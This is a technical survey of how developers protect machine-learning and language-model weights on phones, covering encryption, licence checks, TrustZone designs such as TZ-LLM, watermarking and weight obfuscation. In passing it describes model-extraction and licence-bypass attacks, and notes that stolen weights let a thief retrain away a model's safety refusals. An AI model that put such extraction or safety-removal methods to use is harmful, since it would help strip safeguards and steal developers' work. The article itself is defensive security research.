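A developer who takes no precautions ships the model as an ordinary file in the app package. Anyone who downloads the package can unpack it and copy the weights without running the app or even owning a phone.

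Encrypting the file prevents this. But if the app also contains the key, the device's owner can search for it, or let the app decrypt the model and then read the weights from memory, where they stay until something overwrites them.

Some developers release the key only after a licence check. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how companies that sell face-recognition models do this. With an online licence, each device identifies itself to the vendor, who can count devices and turn some away. An offline licence works without a network, so the vendor can't tell how many devices use it. Developers often left the licence file unprotected in the app, where others could copy it. The researchers found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence used by 12 companies.

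A server can also check the device. In *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the phone's TEE sends the server a signed report on the software it is running. If the server accepts the report, the TEE receives the key and decrypts the model inside its own memory, where the owner can't read it. If the server gave the key to an ordinary app, the owner could read the weights from memory as before. TZ-LLM also runs the model inside the TEE, while Amulet disguises the weights and runs the model on an ordinary chip.

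Apple's Core ML and Samsung's Knox include model encryption, so developers don't have to build their own. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the device decrypts such a model into memory when the app starts using it. From then on, the model is as exposed as any other.

Encryption adds little delay for small models. On a Pixel 6, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. At that rate, an 8 GB language model would take 160 seconds, so its developer would need a faster method, such as using the hardware that phones use to decrypt storage.

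| Measure | Who can still get the weights | When the weights are readable in ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Anyone who can download the app | Whenever the model is loaded, though a thief can simply copy the file |
| Encrypted file with the key in the app | Anyone who can find the key, or inspect the app as it runs | From loading until something overwrites them |
| Key released after a licence check | Anyone with a valid or copied licence who can inspect the running app | From loading until something overwrites them |
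| Platform encryption | Anyone who can inspect the running app | From loading until something overwrites them |
| Key released to a TEE after a device check | Anyone who can break the TEE, or see through the disguise if the weights leave it | Never, if the design works |

### What surveys of apps have found

At the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Sun and colleagues presented the first large survey of how apps protect their models. They searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores for machine-learning software and model files. To tell whether a file was encrypted, they measured how random its bytes looked. They found 1,468 apps with models on the device, and 602 of these (41%) didn't encrypt them. On Google Play, only 26% of apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores.

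The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from memory. They chose 82 apps but could get the model to run in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, not the 66% given in the paper. Most apps had not wiped the model before releasing the memory that held it. One loan app had encrypted its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but this made no difference once the app had decrypted everything to run the models. Since vendors sell the same model to many customers, the 18 recoveries affected 347 apps.

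Nayan and colleagues repeated the survey on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were unencrypted. After removing duplicates, they had about 3,000 models, of which 33.83% were unencrypted. Models reused across apps are therefore less likely to be encrypted, perhaps because many are free public models that nobody needs to hide. Neither survey counted how many of the unprotected models were worth stealing.

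Recovering models from memory was much less successful this time. Nayan and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' tool on ten encrypted models and recovered none of them completely. *THEMIS* (2025) presents a method for watermarking models after they have shipped, which requires extracting them first. It reports that the same approach failed for nearly half of the encrypted models it was tried on. Some came out without the information needed to use them, such as the input format. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function and the tool captured the wrong data.

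These failures reflect the limits of the tools more than the strength of the encryption. In Nayan and colleagues' test, some apps resisted inspection and others never ran their model, again because they required a phone number or bank account. A thief who wants one particular model can open the account and do the rest by hand, but can't do that for thousands of models. Encryption is therefore much better at stopping bulk theft than targeted theft.

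The most recent systematic review, published by Tsiatsikas and colleagues in May 2026, includes no newer survey of apps. The 17 attack papers it covers date from 2021 to 2024. One describes DeMistify, a tool that finds the part of an app that runs the model and writes scripts to operate that part. DeMistify could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%), in some cases bypassing a licence check. This method lets a thief use a model without decrypting its file or understanding its format, but the thief must keep running the victim's app.

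### Models that phone and browser makers ship

Apple includes hundreds of small models in its operating systems, for jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from six system images and two devices. They could read learned parameters in 368 of the files (32%).

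Some of the other 769 may be unencrypted. For compiled models, the test looked for weights stored as plain 32-bit numbers, so it would have missed many stored in smaller formats. Of the 281 blocks of data it classed as readable weights, 43 showed no variation in the samples taken, so they may not be weights.

Apple does protect these models from changes by signing the part of the system that contains them and checking it each time the device starts. The researchers changed 16 bytes of a model that predicts the user's interactions, using a jailbroken test device on which they could suspend this protection. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and they saw no sign that the system checked the file again before using it.

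Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, of a crash, leaked internal build labels and leaked storage paths. Apple declined all three because none of the issues crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report that the weights were readable, so Apple's response doesn't show how it views that issue.

Researchers have also extracted a model from SafetyCore, Google's Android component for detecting sensitive images. They found it in storage, so they didn't need to capture it from memory (*Breaking SafetyCore*, 2025). According to the paper, encrypting the model or downloading it afresh for each use would not have stopped someone with privileged access to the phone. Most software that runs such models is open source, so an attacker can find out where it loads them.

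A much larger Google model, Gemini Nano, is also in circulation. Chrome uses it for scam detection and writing help, and downloads its weights as a 4 GB file, according to beSpacific's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), which reposts a report from The Verge. A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has posted a copy. The undated page, wave-on-discord's *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, says the copy runs in MediaPipe, Google's software for on-device AI, and lists two models fine-tuned from it. Chrome regularly receives new versions, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, so the public copy may be out of date, but it will still work.

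### What a leak costs

Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save $772,040 by stealing a face-recognition model instead of building one. That total includes $725,000 to pay five engineers for a year, $9,000 to label the training images, and $38,040 for storage and computing. A large language model would cost far more to build.

The developer's loss differs from the thief's savings, however, because the developer still has the model and loses only the customers who leave. Sun and colleagues value each of those customers at $10,000 or more. The argument from lost investment is therefore strongest for companies whose product is the model, and weaker for a phone maker that includes its model for free to sell phones, since a rival could hardly ship the same model openly.

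A leak also makes it easier to fool the model. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output, then alter the input in the way that does the most damage. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form that allows this calculation. Attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

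The gap is sometimes narrower. GenDroid, another attack in the review, fooled an Android malware detector 99.12% of the time without access to the detector's weights, using 77 queries on average. If the developer built the model by fine-tuning a public one, an attacker can also use the public original to plan the attack. Smart App Attack, which takes this approach, succeeded against more than 70% of the real apps tested.

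This argument matters most for models meant to prevent fraud. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. Banks and lenders use it to confirm who is applying for a loan. One such model was in 81 apps, so a thief who extracted it from any of them could prepare attacks on all 81. The victims would include people who had never installed the app but had loans taken out in their names.

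A thief who has a language model's weights can also remove its safety training. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Someone who can only send the model questions may trick it into answering some dangerous ones, but can't retrain it.

Leaked weights add little harm if the thief could download a public model that is just as capable and already has its refusals removed. The leak could do much more harm if the developer had trained the model on restricted material, such as unpublished software vulnerabilities.

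### Three reasons to doubt that hiding weights is worthwhile

Protecting a model on a user's phone resembles copy protection for films. The phone has to decrypt the model (or at least disguise it) to run it, just as a player has to decrypt a film to show it. A single user who extracts the weights can then give them to everyone.

This is a strong objection if the developer wants to keep a popular model off the internet for good. It is less convincing if a delay would be enough, as it might be for a company that replaces its model every few months. It also doesn't apply to casual copying. Nayan and colleagues note that even traditional encryption is highly effective against large-scale extraction. Encryption also adds little enough overhead that most developers of proprietary models should use it. A TEE is harder to justify because running a model in one can be slow and takes much more engineering.

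Another objection is that small models have free alternatives. Huang and colleagues point to Google's Gemma 4, which includes two versions designed for phones. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so someone who wants a capable small assistant can download one legally and has less reason to steal Gemini Nano. This objection applies to general-purpose assistants, but not to a model that a hospital-software company has fine-tuned on years of private records, because no public model includes that training.

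The last objection is that a thief can train a surrogate on the model's answers without having the weights. On a phone, the developer usually can't see the questions or limit their number. Mao and colleagues accept this and aim only to stop an attacker from learning more than the answers reveal.

How well this works on real apps is uncertain. Nayan and colleagues tried ML-Doctor, a set of tools for such attacks, on eight models from real apps, but could not load any of them. They then repeated the tool's original experiment on research models and got accuracies of 92% to 94%, in line with the published results. They also note that sending around 10,000 queries noticeably increases a device's power use, but this is unlikely to deter an owner who can plug the device in.

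Copying by query is most practical for a model with a narrow task, such as sorting photos into ten categories. A language model takes longer. Suppose a thief wants 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a phone that produces 10 tokens a second:

100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

A thief who had the weights could run many copies on rented servers and finish in hours, so hiding the weights would slow this kind of copying considerably. But a thief willing to train a surrogate might do better to train it on the outputs of a stronger cloud model, which no protection on the phone can prevent.

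### Marking a model instead of hiding it

A developer who can't keep a model secret may still be able to prove where a copy came from by using a watermark, a hidden signature in the model that its owner can check later. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between signatures in the weights, which the owner can check only with access to them, and secret triggers that make the model respond in a distinctive way. A trigger is more useful against a rival who runs the stolen model on a server, because the owner can test for it by sending a question.

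Watermarks help against a company that the developer can sue, but not much against an anonymous person who posts a file online. They also identify the model's owner, but they can identify who leaked it only if every customer gets a differently marked copy, which would complicate distribution. Apple, for example, ships the same files across its products, and all 22 of the iPad's AI models that Agyemang and colleagues compared in one format were identical to the iPhone versions.

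Other methods restrict where a copy will work. MMGuard, which Nayan and colleagues describe, adds an extra input to the model and makes it give wrong answers unless the app supplies a secret token. A thief who has only the model file can't use it properly. The owner of the phone could still look for the token in the running app, just as they could look for a decryption key.

AttestLLM uses watermarks for a different purpose, which is to stop a device from running any model that its maker has not approved. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a dishonest reseller who replaces the maker's language model with another one, perhaps a worse or less safe one. The maker first adds a signature to each layer of the approved model. For layer i, it minimises

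|Wᵢ · M′ᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁) − Bᵢ| + α‖M′ᵢ − Mᵢ‖²

Here Aᵢ₋₁ is the layer's input for a secret set of test sentences, Mᵢ is the original layer, and M′ᵢ is the marked layer. The secret matrix Wᵢ converts the layer's output into a string of bits that should match the signature Bᵢ. The second term, weighted by the constant α, keeps the marked layer close to the original so that the model works as well as before. Layers that produce larger peak values get fewer bits, because changing them is more likely to harm the model.

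The device then checks the model as it runs:

1. After every 100 tokens, a timer in the TEE calls for a check.
2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the system copies them into protected memory.
3. The TEE decrypts the stored test inputs, runs them through those layers and reads out the bits.
4. If every bit matches, the model continues. Otherwise, the device resets.

The test has to require a perfect match because unmarked models match many of the signature's bits by chance. Across the models Zhang and colleagues tried, unmarked versions matched between 55.5% and 81.3% of the signature, while marked versions always matched all of it.

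Checking a few layers at a time saves work but gives an attacker some chance of escaping. Suppose the model has 36 layers, the attacker has altered 4 of them, and each check examines 4. The chance that one check misses all the altered layers is the number of ways to choose 4 from the 32 intact layers, divided by the number of ways to choose 4 from all 36:

35,960 ÷ 58,905 ≈ 0.61

The chance of passing all ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%. An attacker who replaced the whole model would fail the first check because every layer would be wrong.

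On an Arm board with 16 GB of memory, the checks added 9.3% to the time per token for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models. Running the whole model inside the TEE, a segment at a time, added 473% and 626%, respectively. The watermark barely affected text quality.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a marked 8-billion-parameter model, and the checks caught the change because the model's signature match fell to 84.8%. The unmarked version of the same model scored only 67.7%, so enough of the signature may survive fine-tuning to help identify a stolen copy, although the researchers didn't test it for that purpose.

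AttestLLM relies on the operating system to report which parts of memory hold the model and whether anything has changed them, so it is designed to stop a reseller who swaps the model, not an attacker who has taken over the system. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights, which sit in ordinary memory while the model runs, and the checks have no effect if the copy runs on another computer. On the device itself, the checks would also block an owner who wanted to run a different model.

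## Can a whole language model run inside a phone's protected hardware?

A language model with 8 billion weights can run entirely inside a TEE and generate text almost as fast as an unprotected one, at least on a development board. Phone makers have mostly used TrustZone for much smaller jobs, such as managing keys. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrustZone's secure side typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory, several hundred times less than such a model needs. In the AttestLLM tests, a model ran several times slower when it was run in the TEE a segment at a time. TZ-LLM, which Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in April 2026, keeps the whole model in protected memory and slows each token after the first by less than 5%.

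### How TrustZone guards memory and devices

At any moment, a processor core with TrustZone is in either a secure or a non-secure state. Android and its apps run in the non-secure state. A small TEE operating system and its programs, called trusted applications, run in the secure state. Software switches between states using a special instruction that passes control to a monitor, the most privileged program on the chip.

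Three hardware controllers enforce the split beyond the processor cores:

- **The address space controller** guards up to eight regions of memory and blocks non-secure software from reading them. It also controls which devices can read each region without going through the processor.
- **The protection controller** keeps non-secure software away from the control registers of secure devices. A driver operates a device by writing to these registers.
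- **The interrupt controller** sends signals from secure devices, such as notice that a job has finished, to the TEE.

Each of the eight regions has to be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. An operating system normally scatters a program's memory in 4 KB pages wherever there is room, so an 8 GB model would occupy about two million pages. A controller with eight entries can't record them all.

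A phone maker could reserve an unbroken stretch of memory at startup, but then apps could never use it. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was already using 8.83 GB just after starting. On a test board, permanently reserving 8 GB for a model cut a database's speed from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second. The phone could instead clear a stretch when the user asks a question, but it would first have to copy other programs' pages elsewhere.

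The neural processing unit (NPU) is the part of the chip designed for the matrix multiplications in AI models. Phones assign it to the ordinary world at startup because photo editing, text recognition and other ordinary apps use it. TrustZone can reassign the NPU, but its driver is harder to move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driver for the NPU on their Rockchip board, together with the parts of Linux it relies on, exceeds 60,000 lines. A second copy in the TEE would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. Detaching the NPU from one driver and attaching it to the other takes 32 milliseconds. If the NPU switched between worlds after every layer of a 32-layer model, each token would take at least a second longer.

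### Where the 11.6 seconds go

The simplest TEE design allocates memory when a question arrives and frees it after the answer, so every question begins with a cold start. Wang and colleagues timed the cold start for Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Set-up: start llama.cpp, read the model's description, build the tokeniser | 2.31 |
| Claim contiguous memory for the weights, KV cache and scratch space | 4.35 |
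| Read the encrypted weights from storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 |
| Total | 11.60 |

Decryption accounts for only 8% of the delay. Finding a contiguous block of memory takes almost five times as long. An unprotected app would also have to read the weights from storage if they weren't already loaded.

On the processor cores alone, the cold start is still short compared with prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before producing its first token. Prefill took 165 seconds for a 512-token prompt. The NPU makes prefill 12.5 times faster, which would cut that to about 13 seconds. Access to the NPU therefore matters most for long prompts, and once the TEE has it, the cold start becomes a large share of the remaining wait.

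### Loading one layer while computing another

An ordinary language model uses its layers in the same order for every prompt, so TZ-LLM can prepare each layer's weights while earlier layers are still computing.

If the times above are spread evenly over Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, then for each layer, claiming memory takes about 0.13 seconds, reading 0.13 and decrypting 0.03, while computing a 512-token prompt takes about 0.41. While the NPU works on layer 5, the processor can decrypt layer 6 and the storage can deliver layer 7. The next layer should usually be ready in time with a prompt this long, but with a very short one the NPU finishes sooner and has to wait for storage.

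The processor cores can become a bottleneck because they allocate memory, decrypt weights and do some of the model's computing, such as attention. TZ-LLM first runs any computing that is ready, then prepares the earliest unfinished layer. It also splits the preparation into small pieces so that urgent computing can interrupt it. These interruptions cut the time to the first token by up to a further 16.2%.

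The method also fits TrustZone's demand for unbroken memory. For each new group of weights:

1. Linux clears the memory next to the existing protected region.
2. It reads the encrypted weights into that memory, which is still unprotected.
3. The TEE extends the protected region to cover them.
4. The TEE decrypts them there.

Linux handles only encrypted data, and the TEE doesn't have to copy it into a second buffer. After the model answers, the TEE wipes and returns memory from the far end, so the last layers are removed first and the remaining region stays contiguous. If no other app needs the memory, the early layers can stay loaded, and the model can start processing the next question with them immediately.

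TZ-LLM shortens the set-up stage separately, by saving an encrypted snapshot of the prepared software and restoring it for each question.

### Splitting the NPU driver

Wang and colleagues found that running a single NPU job requires little of the driver's code. The driver prepares the job in memory, writes to the control registers to start it and responds when the job finishes. TZ-LLM puts the code for these steps, about 1,000 lines, in the TEE. The Linux driver still handles scheduling, power management and clock speed.

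The two parts share the NPU as follows:

1. The TEE driver prepares a job in protected memory and places an empty stand-in for it in the Linux driver's queue.
2. When the stand-in reaches the front, the Linux driver hands over the NPU.
3. The TEE driver blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers and redirects its interrupts to the TEE.
4. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
5. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory and starts the real job.
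6. When the job finishes, it returns the NPU to the ordinary world, and Linux schedules the next job.

The order of steps 3 to 5 matters. If the NPU could read protected memory while an ordinary job was still running, that job could copy out the weights. If Linux could still reach the registers, it could start another job that did the same.

A compromised Linux could also try to run the TEE's jobs twice or in the wrong order, so the TEE driver numbers each job and checks the number before starting it. Linux can still stop scheduling the jobs, which would disable the assistant but wouldn't reveal the weights.

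The 1,000 lines are a small part of the code that handles the decrypted model. TZ-LLM also runs llama.cpp and a cryptographic library inside the TEE, and a bug in either could expose the weights.

### From the stored key to the running model

The phone stores the model encrypted with a model key. The model key is itself encrypted with another key, which the hardware reserves for the TEE. Only the TEE operating system can decrypt the model key, and it lets only the trusted application that runs the model use that key. The application decrypts the weights in protected memory and compares them with checksums, in case Linux has supplied altered data.

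This chain doesn't depend on the user's passcode, unlike the keys that protect a chat log. The phone's owner can unlock the device, copy all its files and still have only an encrypted model. The developer must first get the model key into the TEE. A server could send it after checking the device, as in Amulet.

### What the Rockchip tests measured

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. They ran four models with 1.1 to 8 billion 8-bit weights on prompts from conversations, chat summaries and phone-control tasks. They also had another program occupy much of the memory, to make contiguous stretches harder to find.

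| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A simple TEE version with a full cold start and no NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from storage for each question | 5.2–28.3% longer on average | 1.3–4.9% slower on average |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on summaries and phone control, with a 2.5- to 3.7-fold overhead on conversations | 1.3–4.9% slower on average |

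TZ-LLM shows its largest gain over the simple TEE version, but much of that gain comes from the NPU. The comparison with an unprotected model that also loads from storage is the fairest measure of how much protection slows the model. The comparison with an unprotected model already in memory may matter more to a user who asks several short questions in a row, because an ordinary app can keep its model loaded between questions. TZ-LLM can do so too if there is enough free memory, but this leaves less for other apps.

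Medium-length prompts had the highest overhead. Compared with the unprotected model loaded from storage, the first token took 2.5–22.3% longer with 32-token prompts, 22.2–55.3% longer with 128 tokens and 10.2–15.2% longer with 512. For short prompts, the extra work happens while the system waits for storage, and for long ones, much of it happens while the NPU computes. For medium-length prompts, the processor cores are overloaded. A 128-token prompt is about a hundred words, so this could affect many ordinary questions.

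Other apps slowed down slightly. Scores on Geekbench, a general speed test, fell by up to 6.7% while the model was loading and processing the prompt. Image-recognition programs that shared the NPU with the protected model lost up to 3.8% more speed than when they shared it with an unprotected one.

### Whom the design trusts, and whom it protects

TZ-LLM trusts the TrustZone hardware, the monitor, the NPU, the TEE operating system and the software that runs the model. It relies on secure boot to check at startup that nobody has altered the trusted software. It treats Linux, every ordinary app and even the other applications inside the TEE as possible attackers.

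The threat model leaves out physical attacks, side channels and attempts to make the assistant stop working. TZ-LLM itself also leaks two small pieces of information to Linux: how much memory each part of the model requests and how long each NPU job takes. Wang and colleagues think these could reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

The design protects the user much less than the developer, because an attacker who controls Android can still read the question and answer in the ordinary app. *FlexServe*, a later design from the same institute, has the same limit unless another trusted application sends the question. Both designs do protect the KV cache. ORISA restored deleted chats from just a copy of an ordinary app's memory. With these designs, such a copy wouldn't contain the cache, though it might still contain the text the app had displayed.

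Putting a language model in the TEE could even add some risk for the user, because TrustZone's secure side can read the ordinary side's memory. If an attacker found a flaw in llama.cpp that a carefully written prompt could trigger, they would gain a foothold on the secure side. Wang and colleagues limit the damage by running llama.cpp and the NPU driver without special privileges, and they add only about 100 lines to the TEE operating system. The attacker would then need a second flaw, in the TEE operating system or the monitor, to reach the rest of the phone. Attackers have used such flaws in serious attacks on TrustZone, as Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*.

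### Models that don't use all their weights

Loading ahead works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, which divides some of its layers into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. TZ-LLM loads all the experts because the ones needed aren't known until the model chooses them. Wang and colleagues say the model may use the extra weights to answer later questions.

That may not help if the full model doesn't fit in memory. Apple's 20-billion-weight model, for example, uses at most 4 billion weights at a time. At 4 bits each, 4 billion weights take up 2 GB and all 20 billion take up 10 GB. The Rockchip board could read 2 GB a second, so loading all the weights would take five seconds instead of one and require 10 GB of contiguous memory in the TEE.

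The TEE could wait and request only the experts it needs, but Linux handles the file reads and would see which ones it requested. If some experts are used mostly for medical text or a particular language, those requests might reveal something about the user's question.

### Other ways to give a TEE the NPU

The oldest approach is to run the whole model on the processor cores, without an accelerator. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) explored this when on-device models were much smaller, and warned that operations typically ran orders of magnitude slower inside a TEE than outside it. For a language model, most of the delay now comes from not using the NPU. In the *FlexServe* tests, processing a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-weight model took 30 seconds on processor cores and 1.9 seconds on the NPU.

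That gap may shrink. Arm designed its new C2-Ultra processor core to handle more AI work, and Triggs (2026), in *Is the AI chip dead?*, expects it in flagship phones in 2027. A faster processor would make the simplest TEE designs more practical, but finding enough secure memory would still be a problem.

**SecDeep** permanently assigns the accelerator to the secure side. This avoids switching drivers, but ordinary apps can no longer use the accelerator freely, so the design is a poor fit for a phone whose camera depends on the accelerator.

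**StrongBox**, a research system unrelated to Android's key store of the same name, lets both worlds share a graphics processor through one driver in the ordinary world. It reserves a fixed amount of secure memory, which wastes space when no model is running. According to Wang and colleagues, StrongBox also leaves the software that runs the model in the ordinary world, where an attacker could alter it. Moon and colleagues object that it adds code to the monitor, where a bug could compromise the whole device.

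***FlexServe*** does not need contiguous memory. Its small hypervisor removes individual pages from the address tables that Linux uses, much as pKVM does for Android's protected virtual machines. It can claim 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for a contiguous block on the same board. FlexServe keeps the full ordinary NPU driver but runs it in a sandbox while the driver works for the TEE. Switching modes takes 0.21 milliseconds.

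Wang and colleagues rejected page-by-page protection because the extra address tables slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, even when the model was idle. *FlexServe* avoids this slowdown by disabling the tables when the model is idle. But this leaves the memory unguarded, as Wang and colleagues had pointed out, so the TEE must first wipe any weights it has kept there. A phone would therefore have either a slight slowdown all the time or a slower start to the next question.

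*FlexServe* produced its first token 1.85 times as fast, on average, as a version that used contiguous memory, the NPU and overlapped loading. That version resembles TZ-LLM, which the researchers didn't test. The version they did test took longer to claim memory than Wang and colleagues reported on similar hardware, so FlexServe's real advantage may be smaller. The two performed about the same when nothing else was using much memory.

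***ASGARD*** gives the NPU to a protected virtual machine, using the manufacturer's own driver and without changing TrustZone's software. On a Rockchip board, it made a small image-recognition model 2% slower. A small text-generating model was initially 34% slower, because control left the virtual machine and returned each time the model reached an operation that the NPU couldn't perform. Moon and colleagues regrouped the operations to reduce these exits from 38 to 20, which cut the slowdown to 3%.

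*FlexServe* objects that a protected virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system. Moon and colleagues trimmed theirs to 17.4 MB, far smaller than a language model. The bigger concern is that their results may not hold for a language model, since they gave each virtual machine only 512 MB.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a successor to TrustZone that avoids its main limits. It adds a separate type of protected virtual machine called a realm. The hardware keeps a table of which world owns each 4 KB piece of memory and checks it whenever software tries to read or write. A realm can therefore use scattered memory, which the ordinary hypervisor can allocate but not read.

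CCA also separates realms from TrustZone's secure side, so neither can read the other's memory. A flaw in the phone maker's TrustZone software wouldn't expose a model in a realm, and the keys in TrustZone would stay protected if the model's software had a flaw. A developer's server can check the realm's contents and firmware before sending it the weights.

Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues ran eight models in simulated realms. The largest was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights. Running in a realm took 17–22% more instructions than running in an ordinary virtual machine. They used a simulator because no CCA hardware existed in April 2025. The simulator counts instructions reliably but does not measure time reliably, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much slower a real phone would be.

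The researchers also tested whether hiding the weights protects the training data. An attacker tried to work out whether particular images had been used to train two image classifiers. Without the weights, the attacker's success rate fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points, though it rose in a few cases. They didn't repeat the test on language models.

Realms normally can't share protected memory, so two assistants that use the same model would each need a copy. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changed CCA's firmware to let realms share memory once they have checked each other's software. Sharing one language model between two realms reduced the system's total memory use by 16.6–44.4%. On a phone, this could make room for a second assistant.

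CCA doesn't yet solve the NPU problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, notes that realm isolation covers only work done on the CPU. Research prototypes such as ACAI extend it to accelerators, and Arm plans to let realms control devices directly. When Wang and colleagues published TZ-LLM, phones didn't yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines.

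### What phone makers would have to change

An app developer can't adopt TZ-LLM without the phone maker's help, because phone makers generally don't let outside companies run code on TrustZone's secure side. The maker could instead supply one trusted program that runs all developers' models. Each developer would provide encrypted weights and a key, and the maker would need to vet only its own program.

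Wang and colleagues needed only small changes to the operating systems, adding 112 lines to a 17,000-line TEE operating system and 364 lines to Linux. The driver could be harder to change, because chip companies often keep the software that runs models on their NPUs secret. *FlexServe* had to rely on a community project that had reverse-engineered its board's NPU. Wang and colleagues examined Qualcomm's open-source driver and concluded that they could split it too, but they have built only the Rockchip version.

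A protected virtual machine is closer to what Android already offers, since Ang and Jiang describe how AISeal uses one for personal data. For the virtual machine to use the NPU as well, the phone maker would have to let the hypervisor control which memory the NPU can read and reset the NPU between users. Moon and colleagues found that this reset has to go through TrustZone's software on a Pixel 6, which could make switching slower.

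Chip makers could also build protection into the NPU. *SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NPU that encrypts and checks its own memory, using 1.63% more chip area and 6.6% more power. The design is for a separate NPU with its own memory, whereas a phone's NPU usually shares memory with the processor, so the increases in area and power could be quite different on a phone.

Whether this protection is worthwhile depends partly on where else the model is available. Google would gain little by protecting Gemini Nano's weights on Android phones while Chrome downloads them to ordinary computers. A company that licenses a specialised model to a single phone maker would have more reason to want a TEE and could require one in the licence.

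## Can disguised weights be handed safely to an unprotected chip?

TZ-LLM hides the weights by giving the TEE control of the NPU, which requires splitting the NPU's driver and finding gigabytes of protected memory. Weight obfuscation avoids both requirements. The TEE disguises the weights and releases them, an ordinary graphics chip or NPU computes with the disguised copy, and the TEE corrects the result. Researchers have broken the best-known lightweight disguises, at least for models that a company fine-tuned from a public one. Other schemes remain unbroken, but most have passed tests only against attacks designed for something else.

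### How the TEE and the fast chip divide the work

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying by weight matrices. If a layer's input is a row of numbers x and its weights are a matrix W, the layer has to compute xW. An obfuscation scheme does this in three steps:

1. The TEE releases a transformed matrix W′ into ordinary memory.
2. The fast chip computes xW′, which is the wrong answer.
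3. The TEE uses a secret it has kept to turn xW′ into xW.

The TEE also performs the lighter steps between multiplications, such as normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. So in most schemes, data passes into and out of the TEE at every layer, for every token.

This arrangement protects the developer's weights but not the user's conversation. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, these schemes usually run attention on the fast chip too. This gives the chip access to the KV cache, and therefore to the user's words.

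### Why a fully random mask is useless

Suppose the TEE adds a large random number to every weight and releases W′ = W + R. Anyone who looks at W′ learns almost nothing about W. The chip returns

xW′ = xW + xR

so the TEE has to subtract xR. But R is as big as W and has no pattern to exploit, which means that computing xR takes as much work as computing xW. The TEE could have done the original multiplication itself and released nothing.

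BERT-Base, a small language model that researchers often use for testing, has matrices of 768 × 768 numbers. Computing xR for each token takes 768², or 589,824, multiplications. The TEE can reduce this by building R from a column of 768 numbers, a, and a row of 768 numbers, b, so that each entry of R is a number from a times a number from b. It can then compute xR as (xa)b, which takes 768 multiplications for xa and 768 more to multiply the result by b, for a total of 1,536, or 384 times fewer.

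The more efficient mask still changes every weight, but just 1,536 numbers determine all 589,824 entries of R, which creates a pattern an attacker can look for.

### Four cheap transformations

Published schemes mostly rely on four transformations that the TEE can undo cheaply:

- **A sparse mask**, S, changes only a few weights and is zero everywhere else.
- **A low-rank mask**, ABᵀ, changes every weight, but the TEE builds it from two thin matrices with only r columns each. The mask in the BERT-Base example has r = 1.
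- **A column permutation**, Π, puts the columns in a secret order.
- **A column scaling**, D, multiplies each column by its own secret number.

The table shows how the TEE recovers xW from the chip's answer, y = xW′, when W has n rows and n columns.

| Transformation | TEE releases | TEE recovers xW as | TEE's arithmetic per token | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S | y − xS | One multiplication per non-zero entry of S | NNSplitter |
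| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | y − (xA)Bᵀ | 2rn multiplications | LoRO |
| Column permutation | WΠ | yΠ⁻¹ | None, only rearranging | TransLinkGuard |
| Column scaling | WD | yD⁻¹ | n divisions | SOTER, TSQP |
| Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | (W + L)DΠ | yΠ⁻¹D⁻¹ − xL | About 2n multiplications and n divisions | ArrowCloak |

NNSplitter changes only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their true values in the TEE. SOTER multiplies a whole layer by one secret number, the simplest kind of scaling. TransLinkGuard uses different column orders in neighbouring layers, so the TEE has to rearrange one layer's output before the next can use it.

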